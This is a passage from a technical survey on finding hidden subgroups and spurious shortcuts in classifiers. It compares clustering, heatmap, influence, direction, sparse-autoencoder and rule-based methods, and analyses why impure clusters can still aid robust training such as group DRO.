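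A high weight γ on the errors helps because the embedding typically has 128 dimensions, even after Domino has compressed it, and differences along them can easily outweigh the errors. When Eyuboglu and colleagues instead added each example's loss to its embedding as one more number, standard clustering often missed the failing groups. If γ is too high, though, the examples in a cluster may have nothing in common except the kind of mistake the model makes on them.

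Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the proportions of true and predicted classes differ most. This test would miss a cluster with equal numbers of two opposite mistakes, because the proportions would match. Such clusters are less likely because Domino starts the fitting from clusters that each contain almost entirely one combination of true and predicted class. To name a cluster, Domino takes its average embedding, subtracts the average for its most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

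Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known failing group. They created the failures by making one kind of example rare (1% to 10% of its class), correlating the class with another attribute, or mislabelling one kind of example up to 30% of the time. Domino found the group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of the rare groups, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of the mislabelled ones.

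An outside embedding has less of an advantage for spurious attributes than these totals suggest. With the same clustering step, CLIP and BiT embeddings of photographs did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 0.15 in Precision@10. But CLIP's lead over the classifier's embedding was much smaller for correlated groups, and on chest x-rays the classifier's embedding was competitive for those groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the natural explanation that a classifier that relies on an attribute will probably encode it in its embedding.

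A simple baseline that only divides examples by true and predicted class, as Zhao and Zhang's technique does, outperformed Domino on correlated groups in photographs. Domino's advantage was on rare and mislabelled groups, where its Precision@10 on photographs was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE using the same embeddings.

The correlations in these tests were also fairly mild, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, while the correlation between bird and background in the Waterbirds training set is about 0.87. If the class and the attribute each divide the data in half, they disagree in 40% of examples at a correlation of 0.2 and in 10% at 0.8. Ten random examples would then score between 0.1 and 0.4, so a moderate score on correlated groups is less impressive than the same score on rare ones.

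### Heatmaps of what affected the prediction

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, cluster *heatmaps*, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They make the heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the network's output and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it divides the relevance of a unit among the units that feed into it:

$$R_k = \sum_l \frac{z_{kl}}{z_l + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_l)}\, R_l$$

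Here R_k is the relevance of unit k, z_kl is its contribution to unit l in the next layer, z_l is the sum of the contributions to unit l, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with a relevance of 5 receives contributions of 6, 3 and 1, it passes back relevances of about 3, 1.5 and 0.5. A pixel can also have negative relevance, meaning it counted against the prediction.

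ExMap computes a heatmap for every validation image, clusters the heatmaps of all classes together, and divides each cluster by class. Any robust training method can use the resulting groups. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly use *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which refits only the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

Heatmaps should help because they leave out whatever didn't affect the prediction. If the classifier ignores the colour of a bird's legs, the legs get little relevance whatever their colour. But heatmaps can introduce nuisance variation. A bird on the left and an identical bird on the right produce different heatmaps, even if the classifier treats them the same way. ExMap shrinks the heatmaps before clustering, in some settings to as little as 3 by 3 pixels, which should reduce the effect of small shifts.

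Heatmaps also show where the evidence is, but not always what it is. A bird and its background occupy different pixels, as do hair and most of a face. But the colour and shape of a handwritten digit occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap may not distinguish between them.

The worst-group accuracies for a single shortcut show consistent but small gains over clustering the network's features. The two middle columns use DFR with inferred groups, and UrbanCars appears in two versions that each count only one of its shortcuts:

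| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE's clusters | ExMap's clusters | DFR with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

ExMap beats GEORGE by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The training method matters far more. With GEORGE's clusters, DFR's worst-group accuracy is 15.5 points higher than group DRO's on Waterbirds and 29.6 points higher on CelebA. Part of the difference on Waterbirds probably comes from DFR's use of the evenly split validation set, since clusters are much easier to find when the groups are the same size.

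Heatmaps made more difference when Chakraborty and colleagues used both of UrbanCars' shortcuts. The table gives the accuracy gaps, measured as before in percentage points below the average:

| Groups used for retraining | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | −8.2 | −14.2 | −69.0 |
| GEORGE's clusters | −7.0 | −15.4 | −63.4 |
| ExMap's clusters | −5.9 | −9.9 | −30.7 |
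| True groups, background only | −0.3 | −29.2 | −33.2 |
| True groups, both shortcuts | −4.6 | −5.4 | −14.2 |

GEORGE's clusters barely helped, and slightly increased the classifier's reliance on the object. ExMap's clusters reduced all three gaps and more than halved the largest. Heatmaps should work best in this setting because the background and the object are in different parts of the picture. If the classifier relied on the fireplug in one image and the alley in another, the two heatmaps look different.

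Later evidence suggests that clustering heatmaps can work poorly for small groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method that inspired ExMap's clustering step. SpRAy's labels for minority groups were often wrong, with accuracy as low as 20%, and correction methods usually worked less well with them than with the true labels. According to the study, SpRAy is also more likely to pick up features that are confounded by chance when group sizes differ greatly. Chakraborty and colleagues report that ExMap also has failures on pictures where people or other birds appear beside the bird being classified.

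### Grouping mistakes by their cause

One can trace a prediction back to the training examples that led the network to make it, much as a heatmap traces it back to pixels. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) do this in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* with a method called InfEmbed. They want clusters to be *coherent*, meaning that the mistakes in each cluster should be "wrong for the same reason".

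To make this precise, they use the *influence* of a training example z′ on a test example z. This is roughly how much the loss on z would change if one removed z′ from the training set and trained again. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so they use a standard approximation:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes when each of the network's weights changes slightly, and H describes the curvature of the loss. Every test example has a list of influences, one for each training example. A cluster is coherent if its members have similar lists.

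These lists are as long as the training set, so Wang and colleagues compress them. They approximate H⁻¹ by a product Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has only a few columns and λ is diagonal, and give each example the vector

$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^{\top}\, \nabla L(z)$$

which usually has 100 entries. The dot product of two such vectors is the approximate influence of one example on the other. They prove that examples with nearby vectors have similar lists of influences, so running k-means on the vectors should give coherent clusters.

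The effect is easiest to see by considering only the last layer and leaving out H. The similarity of two examples is then

$$(y - p)\cdot(y' - p')\;\times\; x \cdot x'$$

where x is the ordinary embedding, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Suppose the classifier gives one waterbird on land a 10% chance of being a waterbird, so that y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For a waterbird on water that it classifies with 99% confidence, y − p is (0.01, −0.01). The first factor is 1.62 for two birds like the one on land, 0.018 for one of each kind, and 0.0002 for two like the one on water.

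Well-classified images therefore end up close to the origin, where differences in pose hardly matter. GEORGE's loss component has a similar effect, but it puts all the birds of a class with the same loss in the same place. InfEmbed keeps the rest of the embedding for misclassified birds, so it could separate those misclassified because of the land from those misclassified because reeds hide them. But waterbirds on land that the classifier gets right will join the majority near the origin, so InfEmbed's clusters are better suited to explaining mistakes than to serving as complete groups.

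Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the 1,235 test cases described above. The table gives Precision@10, with Domino's score first:

| Data | Rare groups | Correlated groups | Mislabelled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Chest x-rays | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| EEG | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed performed best in every setting except mislabelled EEG recordings, even though it uses no outside network. Its lead on correlated groups was modest, at 0.02 to 0.10. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images with several known blind spots per classifier, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. However, its false discovery rate was 0.15, about twice the earlier method's 0.07.

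A coherent cluster can contain pictures of different subjects. In one ImageNet example, a cluster contained both vine snakes and analog clocks, two classes that a ResNet-18 often misclassified. The training images that most increased the loss on this cluster all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

Wang and colleagues also tested an artificial shortcut in hand x-rays, where the task is to predict a person's age group from their bones. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of people in mid-puberty, but left the test images unchanged. In all three versions, the worst cluster consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of the training images most harmful to it carried the added mark. This is useful for diagnosis, but the failure was easy to find because it affected a whole class. A table of accuracy by class would also have shown it, although not its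 cause.

Wang and colleagues note that the validation data must also contain the kind of mistake one hopes to find. A person still has to look at the harmful training images and work out which feature they share.

### Directions instead of clusters

Any method that puts each image in one cluster has difficulty when attributes overlap. In UrbanCars, perfect clusters would have to isolate the 10 images per class where both the background and the object are unusual. If the embedding has one direction for the background and another for the object, all 200 images per class with an unusual background help to locate the background direction, and an image with two unusual attributes scores high on both directions. Representing k two-valued attributes takes k directions but up to 2^k clusters.

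Zhang, Feng and colleagues, in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, look for such directions with a method called DIM. For each class, they take the CLIP embedding x of every image and a list z of facts about how the classifier handled it, such as the loss, the raw outputs (*logits*) and whether the prediction was correct. They then use *partial least squares*, which finds unit vectors w and h that maximise

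$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}x)\,(h^{\top}z)\big]$$

The vector w is a direction in the embedding along which the classifier's behaviour changes. After finding one pair, the method subtracts what that pair explains from both x and z, then searches the remainder for the next pair. Each image gets a score along every direction. One can assign the image to the direction with the highest score, or keep all the scores as a *soft label*. The directions on which the classifier is least accurate indicate its failures.

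Unlike principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, partial least squares uses information about the classifier. If birds vary greatly in pose but the classifier handles every pose equally well, principal component analysis returns pose and partial least squares does not. The attribute still has to lie along a direction of the CLIP embedding, so partial least squares would miss it in the earlier example of four clouds, where opposite corners shared an attribute value.

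The method can also mix attributes that have the same effect on the classifier. Suppose the background and the object are independent, lie along perpendicular directions of equal strength, and lower the classifier's confidence by the same amount when they don't match the car. The loss, logits and correctness then depend only on how many of the two are unusual. The first direction is the sum of the two attributes, and what is left over is unrelated to the classifier's behaviour, so the method never separates them. This is less likely when there are many classes, because the two attributes will probably push the predictions toward different classes.

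Zhang and colleagues tested DIM on CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad categories as the classes and the five narrower categories within each as the hidden groups. For "aquatic mammals", a ResNet-18 classified 54.6% of the images correctly, but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. They compared DIM with Domino, principal component analysis and Failure Directions. For the similarity column, they paired each class's directions with CLIP's text embeddings of the true group names and added up the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The column shows this sum times 100, averaged over the classes, so five perfect pairs would score 500. The other columns show the share of the weakest groups found and the accuracy on the weakest group after group DRO.

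| Method | Similarity | Weakest groups found | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | 3.1 | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Domino | 12.2 | 35.0% | 25.9% |
| Principal component analysis | 10.8 | 52.5% | not reported |
| DIM | 23.0 | 57.5% | 27.2% |

ERM's worst-group accuracy was 24.8%, so none of these groupings helped much in training. The detection rates also look less impressive next to chance. They are consistent with a test that looked for the two weakest groups in each of the 20 classes, where random guessing would find 40%, or 16 of the 40 groups. If that was the test, DIM found 23 and principal component analysis found 21.

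The results were better on Breeds, a subset of ImageNet with 13 classes of ten groups each. Worst-group accuracy rose from 52.4% with ERM to 66.8% with group DRO on DIM's groups, and to 69.4% with soft labels. Just Train Twice, which needs no clusters, reached 64.7%. Adding outside images that scored high on the weakest directions reached 72.5%.

These datasets don't test the main reason for using directions, however, because their groups don't overlap. Each picture shows one kind of animal, such as a beaver or a whale, and the hidden groups are those kinds rather than combinations of spurious attributes. Zhang and colleagues also applied DIM to Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs with strong spurious cues, and found that a classifier's weak groups for "balance beam" involved children playing and gymnasts on uneven bars. This case is closer to the problem of overlapping shortcuts, but there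 were no true group labels to check the result against.

### Sparse autoencoder features

DIM finds a few directions that relate to a classifier's behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a much longer list of directions without any such guidance. It is a small network that takes an embedding, computes a large set of numbers called *latents*, most of which are zero for any one input, and rebuilds the embedding by adding up one direction for each active latent. Training minimises

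$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda S$$

where a is the original embedding, â is the rebuilt one, and S is a penalty on using many latents. The hope is that each latent will stand for a single concept. If one of them were active exactly when a picture contained water, it could serve as a group label, and pose and lighting would have latents of their own.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show why a latent may instead mix several concepts. When an autoencoder has fewer latents than the data has features, and the features are correlated, it can lower its error by merging part of one feature into the latent for another. This *feature hedging* matters in particular for spurious attributes, which are correlated with the class by definition.

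A short calculation shows how hedging arises. Suppose feature f₁ appears alone with probability p₁ and together with f₂ with probability p₁₂, and f₂ never appears without f₁. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. If there is only one latent, and its direction lies at an angle θ from f₁ toward f₂, the average squared error of the best reconstruction is

$$p_1 \sin^2\theta + p_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

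The error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2p₁₂/p₁, so the latent represents f₁ alone only if the two features never appear together. When f₁ appears in 25% of inputs and f₂ appears in a fifth of those, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on such data and found a ratio of about a quarter. Raising the penalty on active latents did not help, because including some of f₂ never makes the latent active more often.

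If both features have the same strength, the same kind of calculation with the group sizes of Waterbirds gives a latent that mixes "waterbird" and "water" almost equally. Its value would be about 1.41 for waterbirds on water, 0.69 for waterbirds on land and 0.73 for landbirds on water, so it would be useless as a label for water. But among waterbirds alone it would still separate the backgrounds, because the bird adds the same amount to every image. Hedging does more damage within a class when it merges the background with nuisance variation such as pose.

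Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real networks by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and training it further. If the old latents contained parts of other features, those parts should move to the new latents. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, hedging fell steeply as the number of latents grew from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero.

Using more latents also worsens *feature absorption*, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for American cities might not activate for New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. Similarly, a "water" latent could miss every lake, and a group based on it would leave out those images.

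Chanin and colleagues partly balanced the two problems with a nested design, in which the first few latents must rebuild the embedding by themselves. Adjusting how much each level counts improved most of their measures, but a measure of how well one can remove spurious concepts was best at a different setting, for reasons they don't fully understand. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that another change to training produced more distinct latents and removed spurious correlations equally well or better. It suggests that current training methods lead autoencoders themselves to learn shortcuts.

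### Rules instead of learned features

For text, one can avoid the problem of mixed features by defining groups with explicit rules. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ask a language model to look at unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One rule might check whether a sentence contains "never" or "no". The procedure then has three more stages:

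1. Keep the rules that are statistically associated with a class, and confirm the association on separate data.
2. Edit examples so that a rule no longer applies but the correct answer stays the same, and keep the rule only if the classifier's prediction shifts.
3. Divide each class by whether the rule applies, and refit the classifier's last layer on equal numbers from each group.

Clustering can divide the data in a way that has no effect on the classifier, and the editing stage addresses this weakness. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier, ten rules passed the statistical stage. BERT, a standard language network, relied on nine of them, and the related RoBERTa relied on only six. One rule was very strongly associated with a class (an odds ratio of 10), but neither network relied on it.

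Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. Classifiers tend to associate mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity. The rules covered six of the eight identities that annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". Worst-group accuracy with BERT rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same kind of retraining with hand-labelled groups. Rules based on single words reached 68.2% after the same statistical checks.

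The advantage depended on the retraining method. When the classifier was instead trained alongside a model of the bias, single-word rules did better than UNMASK's rules (69.3% against 66.0%).

Rules work regardless of how the network encodes an attribute, because they don't use the network's embeddings. But they can only express patterns that someone can write as code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that rules cannot capture topic, style and other shortcuts without a definite surface pattern. The approach also has no direct equivalent for photographs, because nobody can write a short test on the pixels for "water in the background".

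### What goes into each method

The published scores for these methods come from different tests, so the table compares their components and the kind of entanglement each could plausibly resolve.

| Method | What it groups by | Outside knowledge | Entanglement it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Image-text embedding, true class and predicted class | A network trained on paired images and text | An attribute that is weak in the classifier's embedding but common in descriptions |
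| ExMap | Heatmaps of relevant pixels | None | Nuisance variation that doesn't affect predictions; shortcuts in different parts of an image |
| InfEmbed | Compressed loss gradients | None, but it needs the training data and the network's weights | Mistakes with similar losses but different causes |
| DIM | Directions in CLIP embeddings | CLIP | Attributes that overlap in the same images |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents computed from an embedding | None to train it, but a person has to interpret the latents | Many attributes sharing the same dimensions, if hedging is mild |
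| UNMASK | Rules that are true or false of a text | A language model | Any encoding, provided the attribute can be written as a rule |

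## Do impure clusters still help robust training?

Clustering usually produces mixed groups, whatever one clusters. GEORGE's cluster for waterbirds on land had a guaranteed precision of only 0.19, yet training on such clusters raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. It isn't obvious why a cluster made up mostly of images from other groups should help.

### How far a mixed cluster dilutes the minority

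If a share p of a cluster belongs to the minority group, the cluster's average loss is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = p\,L_{\text{min}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{maj}}$$

where L_min and L_maj are the average losses on its minority and majority members. Group DRO sees only this total, so extra weight on the cluster goes to both kinds of image.

To see how much of the weight reaches the minority, suppose that a class has two clusters and that each gets half of the training weight. Let π be the minority group's share of the class, and let p and r be the precision and recall of the cluster that best matches it. The minority's share of the weight is then

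$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\,p + \frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r/p}\,\right]$$

Perfect clusters would give 50%, and ERM gives π. The table applies the formula to the precision and recall that Sohoni and colleagues report. The last column shows GEORGE's improvement on the same dataset as a share of the improvement group DRO achieves with the true groups.

| Minority group | Precision / recall | Weight under ERM | Weight with equal clusters | Share of group DRO's gain |
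|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, loss component | 0.14 / 0.88 | 6% | 8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.19 / 0.91 | 5% | 10% | 47% |
| Digit 8 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 1.2% | 27% | 62% |
| Blond men, BiT embeddings | 0.93 / 0.68 | 6% | 47% | 96% |

This is only an illustration, because the published figures are thresholds that the clusters exceeded, GEORGE can form more than two clusters per class, and group DRO adapts its weights during training. But adapting the weights can't remove the dilution. Even if all of a class's weight went to the best-matching cluster, the minority's share would be p, or 19% for waterbirds on land.

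The gains rise with purity, and Kumar's result fits this pattern. About half of the waterbirds that Kumar's blurring test flagged were on land, and rebalancing with the flagged images achieved 82% of the gain from rebalancing with the true groups.

A modest increase in weight can matter because training has to choose between imperfect classifiers. Suppose that one network relies on the background and has a loss of 0.1 on majority birds and 2.0 on minority birds. Another relies on the bird itself and has losses of 0.4 and 0.6. Over a whole class with 5% minority birds, the first network has the lower average loss (0.20 against 0.41). In a cluster with a precision of 0.19, the second does (0.44 against 0.46). In general, the cluster's loss favours the second network when

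$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{rise in majority loss}}{\text{fall in minority loss}}$$

With these invented losses, the better classifier has the lower loss on the cluster only when precision is above about 0.18. At 0.14, GEORGE's minimum for blond men, the network that relies on the background would still have the lower loss. So a rather impure cluster can be enough when the better classifier raises the majority's loss only slightly, but a small difference in purity can also change which network has the lower loss.

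The majority images in an impure cluster aren't typical either. Some waterbirds on water that the first network classified badly may show very little water. Giving those images extra weight would discourage reliance on the background, just as upweighting the minority does.

Splitting the data too finely does more harm than mixing some groups together. On undersampled MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number of clusters per class instead of letting GEORGE choose it. Worst-group accuracy was 96.3% with 5 clusters, the true number of digits per class. It was 95.0% with 2 clusters, 94.4% with 25, and 90.8% with 100, which is about three points below ERM's 93.9%.

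### What Lemma 2 guarantees

Sohoni and colleagues' theory deals with errors in the groups through Lemma 2. Lemma 1, described earlier, estimates a group's loss by weighting each example in the class by how likely it is within the group relative to the class. Lemma 2 bounds the additional error from having to estimate those likelihoods. For a fixed classifier, with high probability,

$$\lvert \hat R_c - \tilde R_c \rvert \;\le\; \frac{3M}{\hat\pi_{\min}}\,\varepsilon + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

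Here R̃_c is the estimated loss of group c with the correct weights, R̂_c is the estimate with approximate weights, and M is the largest possible loss. π̂_min is the smallest group's estimated share of the data. The error ε bounds the *total variation distance* between the true and estimated distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

The smallest group appears in the bound because rare groups get large weights. If waterbirds on land are 5% of waterbirds, an image that certainly belongs to that group gets a weight of 20, which can magnify an error in the estimated distribution of the whole class 20-fold. The proof adds this error to the error in the group's own distribution, for a total of at most 2ε/π̂_min + 2ε. Since π̂_min is at most one half, this total is at most 3ε/π̂_min.

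Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the whole training set, so the first term of the bound is about 257Mε. For this term to be less than a tenth of the largest possible loss, ε would have to be below 0.0004. The steps of the proof also work with the group's share of its own class, which lowers the term to 42Mε, but ε would still have to be below 0.0024.

GEORGE's clusters are much less accurate than that. At the minimum precision, 81% of the images in the cluster for waterbirds on land show water, while none in the true group do. So ε is at least 0.81 if the cluster is treated as an estimate of the group, and the bound is many times larger than the largest possible loss. Lemma 2 shows that nearly correct groups give nearly correct losses, but it can't explain why badly mixed clusters help.

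The formula for a mixed cluster is more informative here. If the minority images in the cluster are typical of their group, the cluster's loss differs from the group's by

$$(1-p)\,\lvert L_{\text{maj}} - L_{\text{min}} \rvert$$

This error shrinks as the two losses approach each other. An impure cluster therefore understates the problem most when the classifier is most biased, and less as training reduces the bias.

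The lemma also assumes soft weights, but in preliminary experiments Sohoni and colleagues found that hard clusters worked better.

### Group DRO with uninformative groups

A gain over ERM doesn't prove that the clusters helped, because GEORGE also changes other parts of training. On Waterbirds, its second network used a learning rate a hundred times lower than ERM's and set the penalty on large weights to 1 instead of 0.0001. To help separate the effect of the clusters from the effect of these changes, we can use the two baselines mentioned earlier, in which Sohoni and colleagues ran group DRO on the classes and on random subsets the size of the true groups.

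A random subset of 56 waterbirds would contain about three birds on land, the same proportion as the whole class. Random subsets of a class therefore differ in loss only by chance, so group DRO does not systematically give the minority more weight. Any advantage over ERM has to come from the training settings or from balancing the classes.

GEORGE generally did better than group DRO run on the classes, but on CelebA its loss-component clusters did worse than both baselines. The 27% in the table above is therefore not evidence that those clusters were useful. The matching cluster gave blond men somewhat more weight than a random subset would, but most of the extra weight went to women whose hair colour was hard to classify. The harm from concentrating on those women may have outweighed the benefit of the small increase for the men.

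The comparison is cleaner on Undersampled MNIST, where ERM and every version of group DRO used the same learning rate and penalty. Those settings therefore can't explain GEORGE's 1.8-point gain.

As another check, Yang and colleagues balanced the classes without using clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 62.8% on Waterbirds and 0% on Colored MNIST, far below GEORGE's 76.2% and 76.4%. On UrbanCars, though, class balancing reached 33.7% and GEORGE 35.2%, so the clusters added only 1.5 percentage points.

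Impure clusters can also weaken group DRO's adjustment for small groups. Because small groups generalize worse, Sagawa and colleagues' version can add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, the value used on Waterbirds, the 56 true waterbirds on land would get an addition of 0.27, while a mixed cluster of about 270 images would get only 0.12.

### Good clusters without a gain: skin lesions

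Impurity isn't the only obstacle, since even nearly perfect clusters don't always work as well as true labels and improve on ERM. In ISIC, the skin-lesion dataset, Sohoni and colleagues combined GEORGE's clusters of benign images without a coloured patch, with precision above 0.99 and recall above 0.97. But as described earlier, retraining helped neither this group nor the unlabelled biopsy group that the clusters revealed, and it lowered overall AUROC from 0.957 to 0.927.

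For the images without a patch, one reason is that they make up about half of the benign class. ERM therefore already gives them about half of the class's weight, and balancing the two groups changes almost nothing.

That can't explain the biopsy group, which is 23% of the benign images. GEORGE's cluster for it had a precision of at least 0.77 and a recall of at least 0.92, so by the formula above the group's weight would rise to about 40%. Yet the group's AUROC hardly changed. If Sohoni and colleagues are right that these lesions are inherently hard to classify, changing the weights can't help. Improving the AUROC would require a more flexible model, or inputs with more information about the diagnosis.

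Whether robust training appears to help also depends on the test. Sohoni and colleagues tested how well the classifier separated malignant lesions from benign ones without patches. This test can't reveal whether a classifier has learned that a patch means "benign", because neither set of images contains patches. The experiments on PruSC, a pruning method described below, used malignant images with artificially added patches, and an ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of only 34.4%. The shortcut was therefore a real weakness, even though correcting for it brought no gain on the groups in the GEORGE experiment.

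### Different training methods on the same clusters

GEORGE and SPARE differ in both their clusters and their second stage, so comparing their final accuracies doesn't show which matters more. Yang and colleagues separated the two by training on SPARE's Waterbirds clusters in three ways:

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, as in Just Train Twice | 86.2% | 92.0% |
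| Group DRO | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| SPARE's sampling | 91.6% | 96.2% |

The first result has a margin of ±3.6 points, so it isn't clearly different from the second. SPARE's sampling beats group DRO by 4.0 points in the worst group and by 6.8 on average.

With group DRO as the second stage, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with GEORGE's clusters, 87.6% with SPARE's and 89.9% with the true groups. Switching from GEORGE's clusters to SPARE's therefore raised accuracy by 11.4 points, and the remaining errors in SPARE's clusters lowered it by only about 2.3. The choice of clusters mattered more here than the choice of training method, although Yang and colleagues tuned group DRO with group-labelled validation data, which GEORGE does not use.

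SPARE's sampling may do well because it can compensate for dilution. On Waterbirds, it drew images in proportion to the inverse cube of their cluster's size. If its clusters were as mixed as GEORGE's, about 91% of the waterbirds drawn would come from the smaller waterbird cluster, and about 17% of all waterbirds drawn would be on land. That is close to the 19% limit set by the smaller cluster's precision. Weighting the clusters equally would give 10%.

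SPARE's sampling weights also stay fixed during training. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever cluster has the highest loss, which is a drawback if training can't remove the cause of the high loss.

### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels are one such reason, and they are common in the benchmarks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images and that the makers of Colored MNIST flipped some labels on purpose. It also introduces a test in which up to 60% of minority-group labels are wrong and the other groups are clean.

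A landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird is hard to distinguish from a real waterbird on land by clustering, because both have the background typical of landbirds and a high loss. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, so flipping 2% of the labels at random would produce about 70 of these mislabeled images, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. Giving the mislabeled images extra weight would teach the network to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

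*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates the effect on group DRO with a small artificial dataset. The dataset has two majority groups of 450 examples each and a minority group of 100, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the majority groups. The model was too simple to memorise the wrong labels, so the noisy group always had the highest loss. As a result, group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group and not on the minority group.

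More training could not have fixed this, because when 20% of the labels in a group are randomly wrong, even a classifier that assigns exactly the right probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. A cluster with that much noise will still have the highest loss after the loss on the real minority images has fallen well below 0.50. *Focus on the Common Good* proposes a method, CGD, that sets the weights according to how the groups interact in training, and it avoided concentrating on the noisy group.

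Methods that select individual examples by their loss are also vulnerable. In experiments with noisy labels, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) finds that Just Train Twice gives extra weight mainly to mislabelled examples, which the network then memorises. The paper proposes giving extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule based on a few features can pick out. Such a rule can separate birds on land from birds on water, but can't pick out random labelling errors. With noisy labels, this method had better worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA.

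Clusters impose a similar restriction, but how much it helps depends on what one clusters. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that EIIL effectively separated the misclassified images from the rest. For dogs, this produced groups of 3,495 and 144,378 images, so weighting the groups equally would give each misclassified image about 41 times the weight of any other image. SPARE's two dog clusters were closer in size, with a ratio of about 7.5. Yang and colleagues expect the misclassified images in such realistic data to include many outliers and mislabeled images. After retraining with EIIL, accuracy on minority frogs fell from 80.8% to 69.2%, and average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 93.1%.

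Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE with random labelling errors and had it discard small clusters. GEORGE still beat ERM, by 3 points of worst-group accuracy on MNIST and 4 points of AUROC on ISIC, as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had members. With more errors than that, a cluster of errors can be larger than a real group, so discarding clusters by size no longer works. They did not test label noise on Waterbirds because its smallest group is about 1% of the data.

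Clusters can also help people find the errors. Sohoni and colleagues suggest looking at a few images from each cluster, which is much faster than checking the whole dataset. If a small set of reliably labelled images is available, people can also look for training clusters that hardly appear in that set.

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) proposes GRASP, which clusters examples by the gradient of their loss, a quantity that InfEmbed also uses. The paper tests GRASP with and without outliers. When labelled validation data were available for tuning, GRASP recovered the groups significantly better than GEORGE and had the best worst-group accuracy on three of four datasets, the exception being Waterbirds. It sometimes outperformed group DRO with the true groups, possibly because it focuses more on difficult examples.

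### Using clusters to prune a network

Clusters don't have to serve as groups for group DRO. PruSC uses them to decide which examples should have similar embeddings, then removes the connections in a trained network that keep those examples apart. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and run k-means on the embeddings of all classes together, with eight clusters.
2. Call a cluster dominant for a class if at least 90% of its members belong to that class, and neutral otherwise.
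3. Choose a subset of the training data, typically 10%, with the same number of examples from each class. Start with the examples in clusters that another class dominates, since these probably have the other class's usual spurious attribute. Draw the rest evenly from the remaining clusters.
4. Freeze the network's weights and learn which of them to keep. About half remain.
5. Train the remaining weights for a few more epochs on the same subset.

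The fourth step combines the usual classification loss and a penalty for keeping many weights with a contrastive loss. For an example with embedding z, the contrastive loss is

$$-\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{p} e^{z\cdot z_p^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{n} e^{z\cdot z_n^{-}/\tau}}$$

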